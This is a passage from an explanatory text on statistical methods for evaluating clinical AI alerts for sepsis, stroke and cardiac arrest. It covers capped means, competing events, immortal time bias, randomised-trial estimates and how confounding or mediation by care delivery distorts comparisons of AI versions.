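A patient who never receives the antibiotic has no time to treatment, and the easiest option is to leave that patient out of the analysis. Doing so can make the group with worse care look faster. For example, two groups might each have 100 comparable patients, all flagged for sepsis.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Received treatment at 40 minutes | 50 | 45 |
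| Received treatment at 120 minutes | 40 | 15 |
| Never received treatment | 10 | 40 |
| Mean time among treated patients | 75.6 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Received treatment within an hour | 50% | 45% |
| Mean time, capped at 180 minutes | 86 minutes | 108 minutes |

The mean time to treatment among treated patients is more than 15 minutes shorter in group B, but fewer of group B's patients received treatment at either time. The mean is shorter because many patients who would have been treated late in group A received no treatment in group B, so the mean excludes them. The median among treated patients is 40 minutes in both groups, so it doesn't reveal the problem either.

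The share treated within an hour is calculated from all 100 patients and favours A, though only by 5 percentage points. It does not reflect what happens after the first hour, when the groups differ most.

The capped mean uses more of the information. Evaluators choose a limit, here 180 minutes, and count every patient still untreated at that point as 180 minutes. Group A's total is 50 × 40 + 40 × 120 + 10 × 180 = 8,600 minutes, or 86 per patient. Group B's total is 45 × 40 + 15 × 120 + 40 × 180 = 10,800 minutes, or 108 per patient.

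The result depends on the cap. With a cap of 60 minutes, the means are 50 and 51 minutes, and with a cap of 360, they are 104 and 180. Group A has the lower mean both times, but the difference grows from 1 minute to 76. Evaluators should therefore fix the cap before they see the data, at the time beyond which clinicians would consider treatment seriously late.

A cumulative incidence curve shows the percentage of all patients who have received the treatment by each time after the clock start. Group A's curve stays at zero until 40 minutes, jumps to 50%, and jumps again to 90% at 120 minutes. Group B's rises to 45% and then to 60%. Both curves then stay flat, and the gap between the flat part and 100% is the share of patients who never received treatment.

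The capped mean is the area above the curve, up to the cap. In group A, everyone waits through the first 40 minutes, half the patients wait through the next 80 and a tenth wait through the last 60. That gives 40 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 86 minutes, as before. Reporting the curve, the share treated within the agreed limit and the capped mean shows readers how many patients received care and how long they waited.

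American College of Cardiology's *ALERT* (2026) uses a different summary, the win ratio, which compares every patient in the alert group with every patient in the control group. The patient who had a valve procedure first won the comparison. If neither had one, the patient who saw a specialist team first won. If neither patient had either event, the pair counted as a tie. The win ratio was 1.27 (p = 0.007), so the alert group won 127 comparisons for every 100 it lost.

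This method keeps untreated patients in the analysis and gives priority to the more important event, but a hospital cannot tell from the 1.27 how many more patients received care or how much sooner. Percentages are easier to use. *Automated Alerts to Improve Timely Evaluation and Treatment of Valvular Heart Disease*, from the American College of Cardiology, reports that 13.4% of patients in the alert group had a valve procedure within 90 days, compared with 9.6% of controls. About 23% of the alert group and 18% of controls saw the specialist team.

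### Death, discharge and a ruled-out diagnosis

Some patients become unable to receive the treatment, or stop needing it, before anyone gives it. Statisticians call these competing events. A patient who dies untreated should stay in the denominator and, in a mean capped at 180 minutes, should count as 180 minutes. Entering the time of death instead would make a death after 30 minutes look like prompt treatment.

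Standard survival software can overestimate how many patients receive treatment. If evaluators treat death as the end of observation, the Kaplan–Meier method assumes that the patients who died would have gone on to receive treatment at the same rate as the survivors. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients receive treatment at one hour, 20 die untreated at 90 minutes, 20 receive treatment at two hours, and the last 20 never do. The true proportion treated is 60%. Kaplan–Meier multiplies the 60% of patients still untreated after one hour by the 50% of the remaining 40 patients still untreated after two hours. The result is 30% untreated, which gives an estimate of 70% treated.

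The correct calculation adds up the share of all patients who receive treatment at each time:

F(t) = sum, over treatment times up to t, of S × d / n

Here n is the number of patients under observation who are alive and untreated just before that time, and d is the number who then receive treatment. S is the estimated share of the original group who have had neither treatment nor a competing event. In the example, the first hour contributes 1 × 40/100 = 0.40. After the deaths, S is 0.40, so the second hour contributes 0.40 × 20/40 = 0.20. The total is the correct 60%. The evaluators can draw a second curve for deaths before treatment in the same way.

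In ALERT, 43 patients died in the alert group and 18 in the control group during the 90 days, or about 3.8 and 2.0 deaths per 100 scans. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.02, but it wrongly treats patients of the same clinician as independent. The difference may reflect chance or sicker patients in the alert group, and the published percentages do not show that the messages caused harm.

The win ratio, however, would barely reflect these deaths. Batchelor and colleagues specify that a patient wins only by having the procedure before the other patient has it or stops being observed. If death ends observation, an alert patient who dies on day 10 can't lose to a control patient who has the procedure on day 30. More deaths in the alert group would then slightly reduce its losses. Reporting deaths before treatment for each group would let readers judge this effect.

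A patient who goes home without the antibiotic should count as untreated, but if a patient transfers to a hospital whose records the evaluators can't see, observation should end at the transfer. Ending observation early avoids bias only if it is unrelated to the patient's chance of treatment. ALERT ended observation of a first scan when the patient had another qualifying scan within 90 days. A message about a diseased valve could itself prompt another scan, so this rule might have affected the groups differently.

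A ruled-out diagnosis is harder to handle, because withholding treatment may have been the right decision. Suppose 30 of the 40 untreated patients in group B turned out not to have sepsis. If the groups are alike, about 30 patients in group A did not have it either. Only 10 patients in group A went untreated, so at least 20 of those 30 received an antibiotic they did not need. Most of group A's lead would then come from unnecessary treatment.

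Dropping patients whose doctor ruled out sepsis can make the groups no longer comparable, because an alert can change how often doctors examine patients and record that conclusion. A safer main analysis keeps all patients and shows "ruled out before treatment" as a separate curve. A second analysis can cover only patients who needed the antibiotic, as judged by independent reviewers who don't know which AI version was in use.

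The American sepsis measure shows how excluding patients after the clock starts can affect a result. Under Quality Reporting Center's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2024), a clinician's note of suspected COVID-19 excludes a patient unless a clinician writes within six hours that the patient does not have it. A negative laboratory result alone is not enough. A decision for comfort care within six hours of the start of severe sepsis also excludes the patient, even one who had already waited five hours for an antibiotic. Such a rule can be sensible for judging hospitals, since many of these patients would not want aggressive treatment, but it could hide delays in a comparison of AI versions.

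### Splitting the interval to find the delay

The total interval shows which version is faster, and splitting it into segments reveals which steps take longest. In the emergency visits for suspected sepsis at 12 hospitals, the median time from triage to antibiotic was 3.4 hours, with medians of 2.7 hours from triage to order and 0.6 hours from order to infusion. An alert that helped doctors recognise sepsis sooner could therefore have saved much more time than a faster pharmacy.

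Those two medians add up to 3.3 hours rather than 3.4, because the patient with the median wait for an order may not have the median wait for the drug. Means do add up if every segment covers the same patients.

An individual case can look quite different from the average. The 67-year-old woman waited 2 hours 10 minutes from her first abnormal signs to her first dose:

| Segment | Minutes |
|---|---|
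| First abnormal signs to alert | 15 |
| Alert to opening | 25 |
| Opening to decision | 25 |
| Decision to order | 15 |
| Order to first dose | 50 |

A more sensitive AI version could have saved her at most 15 minutes. The longest segment, 50 minutes, came after the order, and the hospital could divide it using the drug cabinet's log. *Poor Compliance with Sepsis Guidelines in a Tertiary Care Children's Hospital* describes using such records to examine antibiotic delays in an emergency room where nurses fetched and prepared the drugs themselves. If the woman's nurse took the drug from the cabinet at 03:55, then 35 of those 50 minutes passed before anyone fetched it, and a message telling the nurse that the order was waiting would have helped more than a ready-mixed antibiotic.

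Each segment includes only patients who reached its first step. Suppose doctors using version 1 order antibiotics for 80 of 100 flagged patients, while doctors using version 2 order them for only the 40 who are most obviously ill. Nurses may well hurry for those 40, so version 2 would have a shorter time from order to dose even though half as many patients had an order. Evaluators should report how many patients entered and completed each segment beside its time, and use the total interval for all patients to decide which version led to faster treatment.

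## Finding out whether faster or fuller care helped patients

Trials of clinical AI often use time to treatment as their main outcome because they need far fewer patients to show a difference in time than a difference in deaths. A few hundred patients can be enough to detect that treatment started ten minutes sooner, but detecting any resulting drop in deaths might take tens of thousands.

A shorter time to treatment helps patients only if the treatment works, works better when given early, and reaches the patients who need it. It also helps only if staff don't save the time by making other patients wait longer.

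How much an earlier antibiotic helps depends on the patient. International sepsis guidelines base the recommended timing on how probable sepsis is and whether the patient is in shock (Gross, Donahue and colleagues, 2025, *Mortality and Antibiotic Timing in Deep Learning-Derived Surviving Sepsis Campaign Risk Groups*). Saving half an hour may matter a great deal for a patient in shock and very little for a stable patient who may not have sepsis, but it shortens the average time to antibiotics by the same amount in both cases.

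An invented example shows how the other two conditions can fail. Suppose that in one month an alert brings antibiotics forward by an hour for 20 patients with sepsis and lowers each one's risk of death by 1 percentage point, which prevents 0.2 deaths. It also leads doctors to give antibiotics to 40 patients without sepsis, raising each one's risk by 0.25 points (0.1 added deaths), and delays care for 30 other patients, raising each one's risk by 0.2 points (0.06 added deaths). Overall, the alert prevents 0.04 deaths, a fifth of the number prevented by the faster antibiotics alone. If the two harms had been twice as large, the alert would have caused more deaths than it prevented, with no change in the time to treatment for patients with sepsis.

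### Stroke: minutes saved, disability unchanged

Stroke should be a good case for judging an AI by time to treatment, because the treatment works and delay reduces its benefit. In a large-vessel occlusion, a clot blocks one of the main arteries that supply the brain. Doctors can remove the clot by thrombectomy, usually through a catheter inserted at the groin. AI software can look for the blockage on a CT scan and alert the stroke team within minutes.

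*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested such alerts at four hospitals in the Houston area. The hospitals switched on the alerts one after another in random order, except that the academic hospital was assigned to go last. The trial included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, 140 before the alerts and 103 after. With the alerts, the time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2).

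Ninety days later, 42% of patients treated after the switch could live independently, compared with 32% of those treated before it. The difference was consistent with chance, and the adjusted odds ratio of 1.3 had a confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0, which is too wide to show whether the switch reduced or increased disability. The trial was always unlikely to settle this question. If saving 11 minutes raised the share of independent patients from 35% to 37%, a trial would need about 9,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

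Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, a much larger drop than saving 11 minutes could explain. The comparison was unadjusted, and Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues write that the reason for the drop is not immediately clear. They note that the later patients had fewer blockages of the internal carotid artery and fewer serious brain haemorrhages, though neither difference was statistically significant. Although the trial is fair evidence that the alerts saved time, it is poor evidence that saving time prevented deaths.

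Even the 11 minutes may not be due to the AI's reading of the scans. The alerts came with a phone app in which the whole team could view the images and message each other, and staff knew that colleagues could see how quickly they worked. The trial also included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it can't show whether the alerts changed who received one.

*CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) shows how an interval can shrink for reasons that have little to do with the AI. It covered 265 patients whom two smaller Catalan hospitals transferred to a stroke centre in Barcelona, 129 before and 136 after remote neurologists began to see the AI's results. The software estimated the probability of a large-vessel occlusion from a plain CT scan. The researchers hoped neurologists would use this estimate to order a transfer without waiting for a CT angiogram, a scan with injected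 dye that shows the arteries. Neurologists were free to ignore the AI, and the study was not randomised.

They did not order transfers significantly sooner. After adjustment, the median time from arrival to the transfer request was 2.4 minutes shorter in the AI period (confidence interval 6.2 minutes shorter to 4.5 minutes longer). But the time from arrival at the first hospital to the start of thrombectomy fell by 31 minutes (14 to 61).

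Most of that gain probably came from additional angiograms at the smaller hospitals. The share of patients who had one there rose from 28% to 81%, and the share who needed repeat imaging at the stroke centre fell from 79% to 42%. Olive-Gadea and colleagues think the increase came about because the scan became more widely available in the local radiology departments. The AI was supposed to make these scans less necessary, so a hospital that bought the software to save 31 minutes could easily save less.

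Disability at 90 days was about the same in both periods (odds ratio 1.01, 0.59 to 1.71). Only 111 of the 265 patients had a thrombectomy, and faster thrombectomy could not have helped the rest, so the odds ratio might not show a real benefit. The study also left out patients who stayed at the smaller hospitals, so it would have missed any harm to patients who were not transferred because the AI's result was falsely reassuring. This could happen, because 20 of the 69 transferred patients whom the AI rated as low probability on the plain scan went on to have a thrombectomy.

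### Sepsis: fuller care, uncertain survival

Researchers have studied sepsis alerts in more varied ways. Many studies measure completion of a bundle, a set of tests and treatments that patients should receive within a few hours.

The best-known result is for TREWS, the alert that clinicians often evaluated. According to Taj and colleagues, a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues compared 6,877 patients with sepsis by whether a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) examined COMPOSER, a model that alerts nurses in two San Diego emergency departments. The study compared 145 days with the alert against a statistical forecast based on the previous 705 days.

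Two trials used random assignment. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, an automated system paged clinicians about patients with suspected sepsis who were at risk of missing the three-hour bundle. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) tested a large language model that checks records against SEP-1, the American sepsis quality measure, almost in real time. Clinical Trials Arena reports that physicians in that trial treated 301 patients.

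| Comparison | Faster or fuller care | Deaths | Overtreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS: alert confirmed within three hours or not | Prompt confirmation defines the groups | 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation | Unknown, since every patient in the analysis had sepsis |
| COMPOSER: actual result or forecast without the alert | Bundle 53.4% or 48.4%; timely antibiotics 84.6% or 82.8% | 9.5% or 11.4% | Not evaluated in patients without sepsis |
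| Automated pages or none (randomised) | Bundle delivered to 22.7% or 17.1% | 8.4% or 8.3% | Antibiotics stopped early in 35.1% or 33.4%; all cultures negative in 69.0% or 68.2% |
| Language-model feedback or none (randomised) | SEP-1 compliance 82.9% or 70.1% | No significant difference at 30 days | SEP-1 compliance can't show it |

Care and survival moved together in the two non-randomised studies. In the two randomised trials, care improved without a detectable change in deaths.

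Both randomised trials were small, so fuller care may still help patients. The trial of automated pages had 1,377 patients and could not rule out a fall or a rise in mortality of almost 3 percentage points. It was the only one of the four studies to check directly for overtreatment, and it found little sign of it.

A randomised trial of the automatic message to pharmacists that led to earlier antibiotics had more encouraging results. Taj and colleagues report that, among its 598 patients, the group assigned to the message also spent more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5 in the other group. Across the nine studies in their review, they rated the evidence for better care as moderate certainty and the evidence for better patient outcomes as low certainty. Three of the four studies that reported fewer deaths were not randomised.

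COMPOSER's result depends heavily on the forecast. Mortality fell 0.8 points, from 10.3% before the alert to 9.5% after it. The other 1.1 points of the estimated 1.9-point benefit come from the statistical model's forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen to 11.4%. That forecast may be right, since it accounts for seasons and for how ill patients were, but nobody can check it.

The additional bundles also seem too few to explain the estimated drop in deaths. Among the 1,152 patients treated after the alert began, a 5-point rise means about 58 more complete bundles, while the researchers estimate 22 fewer deaths. For the bundles to explain all of those deaths, more than one in three of the additional bundles would have to have saved a life. Bundle completion also rose at both hospitals, but mortality fell significantly at only one. Perhaps the alert helped in ways that the bundle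 doesn't measure, such as closer attention from nurses, or perhaps the forecast predicted too many deaths.

An alert can also lower the measured death rate by changing which patients count as having sepsis. Suppose 15 of 100 patients with recognised sepsis die. An alert then leads doctors to recognise sepsis in 25 more patients with milder illness, one of whom dies, as would have happened without the alert. Mortality falls from 15% to 12.8% (16 of 125), although the alert has saved nobody. A Lausanne study, *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection*, found lower mortality among patients whom an algorithm classified as having sepsis. Doctors on the same wards also began to record the diagnosis more often, so the lower mortality may reflect lives saved or a change in which patients were counted.

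In San Diego, the number of patients with sepsis rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day. Their organ function and lactate levels at the onset of sepsis were similar in both periods, which is evidence against a large influx of milder cases. Evaluators can avoid this uncertainty by counting deaths among all emergency patients, or among all patients whose score crosses the threshold, whether or not anyone diagnoses sepsis.

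Overtreatment should also be counted across all patients seen. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) argues that an alert should speed up care without worsening overtreatment, and cites a pooled analysis of 22 emergency-department studies in which sepsis alert systems were associated with 19% lower mortality. A hospital could count courses of antibiotics per 1,000 patients seen and have independent reviewers judge whether those in a sample were necessary. Studies that include only patients with sepsis can't detect unnecessary antibiotics, however many patients they have.

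### Do patients do better when staff answer the alert?

The TREWS comparison suggests that patients benefit when clinicians respond promptly. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a similar but stronger claim in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*. They studied DeepCARS, which estimates the risk of cardiac arrest from four vital signs, at a Korean university hospital in 2023. Of 35,627 ward admissions, 2,906 triggered an alert. In 1,409 of these, staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours, and the researchers called these the AI-guided group. They called the other 1,497 the usual-care group.

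| | Answered within 24 hours | Not answered |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest on the ward | 1.06% | 2.07% |
| Death in hospital | 1.70% | 2.74% |

Among answered alerts, adverse outcomes were 10 times as frequent after delays of 20 to 24 hours as after responses within 4 hours. The main limitation is that nobody assigned patients to a quick or a slow response, so this difference does not show that answering within 4 hours prevents nine in ten of these events. The tenfold figure must also depend on a small number of patients, because only 15 in the answered group had a cardiac arrest and 24 died.

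The hospital's rapid-response team worked from 07:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, at most 55 of the 168 hours in a week. Suppose 100 alerts occur while the team is on duty and 100 while it is off duty. Suppose also that the risk of death is 5% in the first group and 10% in the second, regardless of how staff respond. Staff answer 80 of the on-duty alerts and 20 of the off-duty alerts. Of the 100 patients whose alerts are answered, 4 + 2 = 6 die, compared with 1 + 8 = 9 of the 100 whose alerts are not. Answering the alerts appears to prevent a third of the deaths, but the difference arises only because most of the answered alerts occurred while the team was on duty, when the risk was lower.

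Staffing confounds the comparison because it affects both the response and the outcome. Park and colleagues acknowledge that many patients in the usual-care group were admitted outside the team's hours. They adjusted for the weekday of admission, but not for the hour of the alert or the patient's other illnesses.

How ill patients are can bias the comparison in either direction. Patients whose alerts were answered scored slightly higher on a standard early-warning scale at the time of the alert, which would make answering look less useful than it is. They were also two years younger on average and less ill on admission, which would make it look more useful. In sepsis, doctors may treat the most obviously ill patients first, and if many of them die anyway, fast treatment can look harmful.

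Patients' conditions also change after the alert. A patient may go unnoticed for 20 hours and then deteriorate so badly that staff rush to the bedside. The record shows a late response followed by a cardiac arrest, but the deterioration caused the response. This could account for much of the tenfold difference.

Doctors may leave an alert unanswered because the patient is dying and more treatment would be futile. Park and colleagues excluded patients with a do-not-resuscitate order, which removes the clearest cases but keeps patients whose doctors had decided further treatment was futile and had not yet written the order.

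Nurses answering a COMPOSER alert faced a similar choice. For one example patient, an 80-year-old man, the researchers' model predicted antibiotics 7.7 hours after triage if the nurse chose "Will notify MD immediately" and 14.5 hours if the nurse chose "No infection suspected". An obvious infection would prompt both the first answer and faster antibiotics, so the nurse's choice may have saved much less than the 6.8-hour difference.

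### Immortal time bias

Grouping patients by what happens after the alert creates another error, even if staff choose at random which alerts to answer. Suppose 200 patients each trigger an alert. Staff plan to answer half of the alerts 12 hours later and never answer the other half, and answering has no effect on any patient. In each group of 100, 6 patients have a cardiac arrest in the first 12 hours and 4 have one later.

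The 6 patients who have an arrest before their planned response never get it, so an evaluator who groups patients by the response they actually received puts these 6 with the patients whose alerts went unanswered.

| | Answered | Not answered |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 94 | 106 |
| Cardiac arrests | 4 | 16 |
| Rate | 4.3% | 15.1% |

The response seems to prevent more than two-thirds of cardiac arrests, even though it has no effect. Patients in the answered group could not have had an arrest during the first 12 hours, because an arrest then would have put them in the other group. Statisticians call this period immortal time.

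The Korean study is open to this bias because it grouped patients by what staff did in the 24 hours after the alert. Its survival curves also start at the response for patients whose alerts were answered but at the alert for the others, so they leave out the hours between alert and response only for the first group.

Immortal time probably doesn't explain the tenfold difference between late and early responses. If staff answered an alert after 20 hours, the patient had to survive those 20 hours first, which should make late responses look safer than they are.

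One remedy is a landmark analysis. The evaluator picks a time after the alert (the landmark), here 12 hours, and includes only patients who have not had an arrest by then. The evaluator then groups these patients by whether staff have responded by the landmark and counts only later arrests. In the example, each group has 4 arrests among 94 patients, so the false benefit disappears. The landmark has to be the same for everyone, and the method misses any benefit that a response produces before it. The method also does not correct for confounding by staffing or severity.

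Park and colleagues estimated how much confounding it would take to explain their result. The E-value for cardiac arrest was 3.11. To account for the whole difference, an unmeasured factor would need to be associated with both the response and the outcome by a risk ratio of at least 3.11 each, beyond the factors already in the analysis. But risk ratios of 1.54 would be enough to make the result consistent with no effect. In the staffing example, unanswered alerts were four times as likely as answered ones to come when the team was off duty, and off-duty alerts carried twice the risk of death, so both ratios are above 1.54. An E-value also does not measure the effect of immortal time, which is not a form of confounding.

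Kim and colleagues compared the periods before and after the same software was introduced, which avoids sorting patients by how staff responded, and found a 21% fall in cardiac arrests. The study of answered alerts found a 46% fall. The gap between these figures does not measure the bias, because the hospitals differed and the 21% covers all admissions rather than only those with an alert. When Kim and colleagues matched patients by hospital and calendar year, they estimated a 27% reduction in arrests, with a confidence interval from a 60% reduction to a 32% increase. The reduction in deaths remained significant. A randomised trial of the software is under way at several hospitals.

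### What a randomised alert can show

The main analysis of a randomised trial compares everyone assigned to the alert with everyone assigned to the control group, including patients whose alerts nobody answered. Leaving those patients out would let differences in staffing and severity bias the comparison, because the control group has no matching set of patients to leave out.

Suppose a randomised alert raises the share of patients who receive timely treatment from 55% to 70% and lowers mortality from 18.0% to 17.4%. Switching on the alert then reduces mortality by 0.6 percentage points, or 6 deaths per 1,000 patients.

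A doctor might also want to know how much timely treatment helped the patients who received it because of the alert. Of every 100 patients, 55 would have had timely treatment anyway and 30 went without it despite the alert. If the alert works only by making treatment timely, the whole reduction in deaths must come from the remaining 15:

(18.0 − 17.4) / (70 − 55) = 0.6 / 15 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

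So timely treatment lowered the risk of death by an average of 4 points among patients whose treatment the alert changed. Nobody can identify these patients, because in the alert group they look like everyone else who received timely treatment. The 4-point estimate does not apply to the other 85 patients. The 55 whom doctors treat promptly without an alert may be more obviously ill, and might benefit either more or less from prompt treatment.

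The assumption that alerts help only through timely treatment can easily be wrong. If closer monitoring or additional fluids produced half the benefit, timely treatment accounted for 0.3 points rather than 0.6, and the benefit per patient whose treatment changed is 2 points rather than 4. For an alert like the one in Taiwan, which only asked doctors to pay attention, no single treatment could go in the denominator.

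The definition of "timely" can cause the same problem. With a three-hour limit, treatment is still late if an alert moves a patient's antibiotic from ten hours to four. If the earlier dose saves the patient, the 0.6 includes the prevented death but the 15 excludes the patient, so the estimate is too high. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the full distribution of treatment times in the two groups.

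The calculation also assumes that the alert never prevents timely treatment. The 15 may be a net figure, such as 20 patients who gained timely treatment and 5 who lost it. If the risk of death fell by 5 points for each of the 20 and rose by 8 points for each of the 5, there would be 1.0 fewer deaths among the 20 and 0.4 more among the 5. The net result would still be 0.6 fewer deaths, and the formula would still give a reduction of 4 points, which is not the effect in either group.

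One patient's alert must not affect another patient's care either. When both groups share a ward, nurses may leave a control patient waiting while they answer an alert, which makes the alert look better than it is. Doctors may also learn from the alerts to recognise sepsis sooner in everyone, which makes the alert look worse than it is. These effects can distort both the 0.6 and the 4. Assigning whole wards or hospitals to one group or the other reduces the problem but requires more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar care and outcomes.

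Even when every assumption holds, the estimate can be too uncertain to use. With 2,000 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.6-point fall in deaths runs from about 1.8 points more deaths to 3.0 points fewer. Dividing by 0.15 widens the interval to between 12 points more deaths and 20 points fewer. A trial that randomised individual patients would need more than 60,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 18.0% to 17.4%.

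The estimate becomes less certain as the change in care gets smaller. In the trial of automated sepsis pages, bundle delivery rose by 5.6 percentage points and mortality was 0.1 points higher. Dividing the change in mortality by the change in delivery gives an estimate that each additional bundle raised the risk of death by about 2 points, plus or minus roughly 50 points. The trial shows that the pages improved care, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the additional care saved lives.

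## Why unequal delivery of care distorts a comparison of AI versions

A hospital with a sepsis alert needs to know whether a new version is better than the old one. If evaluators compare deaths under each version, the result depends both on which patients that version flagged and on how well staff treated those patients.

In an invented example, a hospital sees 1,000 patients with sepsis under each of two AI versions. Mortality is 20% without timely treatment and 15% with it, and only flagged patients, but not all of them, get timely treatment. Version 1 flags 60% of the patients, and staff treat 80% of those in time. Version 2 flags 70%, but staff treat only 60% of those in time.

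| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 2 with 80% delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 700 | 700 |
| Treated in time | 480 | 420 | 560 |
| Deaths prevented | 24 | 21 | 28 |
| Deaths | 176 | 179 | 172 |

Version 2 detects sepsis better than version 1, but 3 more patients died under it. If staff had treated 80% of its flagged patients in time, there would have been 4 fewer deaths than under version 1. To match version 1's number of deaths, staff would have had to treat 480 of version 2's 700 flagged patients in time, or about 69%.

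An evaluation would need about 250,000 patients with sepsis per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 176 and 179 deaths per 1,000. Evaluators are more likely to notice that 48% of patients with sepsis received timely treatment under version 1 and 42% under version 2. This gap also makes version 2 look worse, although it is the better detector.

### Splitting the difference between model and delivery

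Better detection prevented some deaths, but poorer delivery of care caused more, leaving a net increase of 3. An evaluator can separate the two effects by changing detection and delivery one at a time.

| Order | First change | Second change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | Version 2 replaces version 1, delivery stays at 80%: 176 to 172 (−4) | Delivery falls to 60%: 172 to 179 (+7) | +3 |
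| Delivery first | Delivery falls to 60%, version 1 stays: 176 to 182 (+6) | Version 2 replaces version 1: 182 to 179 (−3) | +3 |

The total is the same in either order, but the model's share is 4 deaths prevented if the model changes first and 3 if delivery changes first. The shares differ because the number of patients treated in time is the number flagged multiplied by the delivery rate. Version 2 flags 100 more patients, and staff treat 80 of them in time at 80% delivery but only 60 at 60%. Treating the other 20 in time would prevent one more death. If the model changes first, that death counts as prevented by the model and then as lost through poor delivery, but if delivery changes first, it appears in neither figure.

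Yang and colleagues define a similar interaction, which measures whether the effect of letting clinicians modify recommendations changes when execution is constrained.

Neither order is generally more correct. A hospital that reliably delivers 80% should expect version 2 to prevent 4 deaths, and a hospital that delivers 60% under either version should expect it to prevent 3. An evaluator could average the two orders and report −3.5 for the model and +6.5 for delivery, but those averages would not apply to either hospital.

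The split also doesn't explain why delivery was worse under version 2, and the verdict on version 2 depends on the reason.

### Delivery that would have differed anyway

Suppose the hospital used version 1 in summer and version 2 in winter, when many nurses were ill. On fully staffed shifts, staff treat 90% of flagged patients in time, whichever version is running. On short-staffed shifts, they treat 50%. Three-quarters of the summer patients arrived on fully staffed shifts, compared with one-quarter of the winter patients, so the overall rates of timely treatment are 80% for version 1 and 60% for version 2, as in the example.

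| Deaths per 1,000 patients with sepsis | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully staffed shifts | 173 | 168.5 |
| Short-staffed shifts | 185 | 182.5 |
| All shifts, as they occurred | 176 | 179 |

Version 2 has fewer deaths than version 1 on both kinds of shift but more deaths overall, because most of its patients came when staff were scarce. With the summer staffing, version 2 would have had 172 deaths, compared with 176 for version 1. With the winter staffing, the figures are 179 and 182. The split therefore gives two estimates of the model's effect, four fewer deaths with summer staffing and three fewer with winter staffing.

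Staffing is a confounder here. *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* gives three conditions for a confounder: it is an independent risk factor for the outcome, it is related to the exposure but not affected by it, and it is not on the pathway from exposure to outcome. The exposure here is the AI version. Winter staffing meets these conditions because it affects survival and coincided with version 2, which did not cause the nurses' illness.

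Season can confound the comparison in other ways, for example if patients are sicker in winter. Site can confound it if the better-staffed hospital in a group gets the new version first, and staff experience can if new junior doctors start in the same month as the new version.

A hospital confounds the comparison if it revises its protocol or changes who receives the alerts when it introduces the new version. Boussina and colleagues sent COMPOSER's alerts to nurses because nurses open patients' charts often, whereas an emergency doctor with 15 to 20 patients could miss an alert that appears only in an open chart. The nurses passed on about 55% of the alerts to doctors, and the patients in those cases were more likely to receive timely antibiotics, although the nurses may have chosen the clearest cases. If another hospital sent version 1's alerts to nurses and version 2's to doctors, it could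 mistake an effect of changing the recipient for an effect of the model.

Operating conditions also change while a version stays the same. *Validation is not enough* followed four AI systems in clinical use for 18 to 24 months. Their architecture, features, thresholds and intended use stayed the same but their behaviour changed, which the study attributes to the conditions in which they operated. Version 1's results from two years ago may therefore be a poor baseline for version 2.

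### Delivery that the version itself changed

Now suppose the hospital used both versions in the same months, on similar wards with the same staffing and protocol. Version 2 sends many more false alarms, and nurses learn to leave its alerts for later. Version 2 is then the cause of the 60% delivery, so the 3 additional deaths are part of its effect. If the hospital can't change version 2, it should keep version 1. Version 2 could achieve the figure of 172 deaths if staff responded to its alerts as they do to version 1's, and that might justify raising its threshold. Raising the threshold would create a third version and would also flag fewer patients with sepsis.

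Delivery is a mediator in this case, meaning that the AI version changes delivery, which in turn changes the outcome. A version can affect delivery through trust, the burden of false alarms and the clarity of the display.

A mediator can also favour the new version. Wong and colleagues found that, at equal sensitivity, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version of Epic's sepsis model had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the second. Staff might respond to the second version's alerts more readily because fewer are false. The study did not measure this, but any resulting improvement in care would be part of the second version's effect, so an evaluator should not remove it.

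Often both kinds of cause are present. The answer then depends on how much of the 20-point drop in delivery version 2 caused.

| Share of the drop caused by version 2 | Delivery with version 1's working conditions | Deaths under version 2 | Compared with version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 172 | 4 fewer |
| Half | 70% | 175.5 | 0.5 fewer |
| All | 60% | 179 | 3 more |

The recorded flags, treatments and deaths are identical in all three rows, so evaluators cannot use them to tell which row is true. Evaluators need to know what else changed, or to assign the versions at random so that staffing and season are alike on average across versions.

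The same variable, such as staffing, can be a confounder in one hospital and a mediator in another. A winter staff shortage is a confounder. If managers hire another nurse to cope with version 2's false alarms, staffing is a mediator because the version changed it, and the nurse's salary is part of version 2's cost.

Staff experience can be just as ambiguous. Doctors who have used version 1 for two years may respond slowly to version 2 in its first month because they are still learning the new screen. A hospital that switches should expect this delay. But any new version might cause a similar delay, so the first month is a poor guide to how version 2 will perform in its second year.

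Whether evaluators can adjust for a variable depends partly on when its value was set. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* applies this rule to patients' own use of AI during therapy. Researchers can adjust for use measured before treatment, as they would for any baseline characteristic, but not for use that the treatment has altered. Similarly, evaluators can usually adjust for a staff roster fixed before the hospital chose its AI version, but they cannot treat the share of alerts that nurses answered in the same way, because the AI version may have affected it.

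### What adjusting for adherence can do

Adjusting for adherence or delivery to make a comparison fair can give the wrong answer if the AI version affected who received treatment. Evaluators might make this adjustment by comparing treated patients under one version with treated patients under the other, and doing the same for untreated patients.

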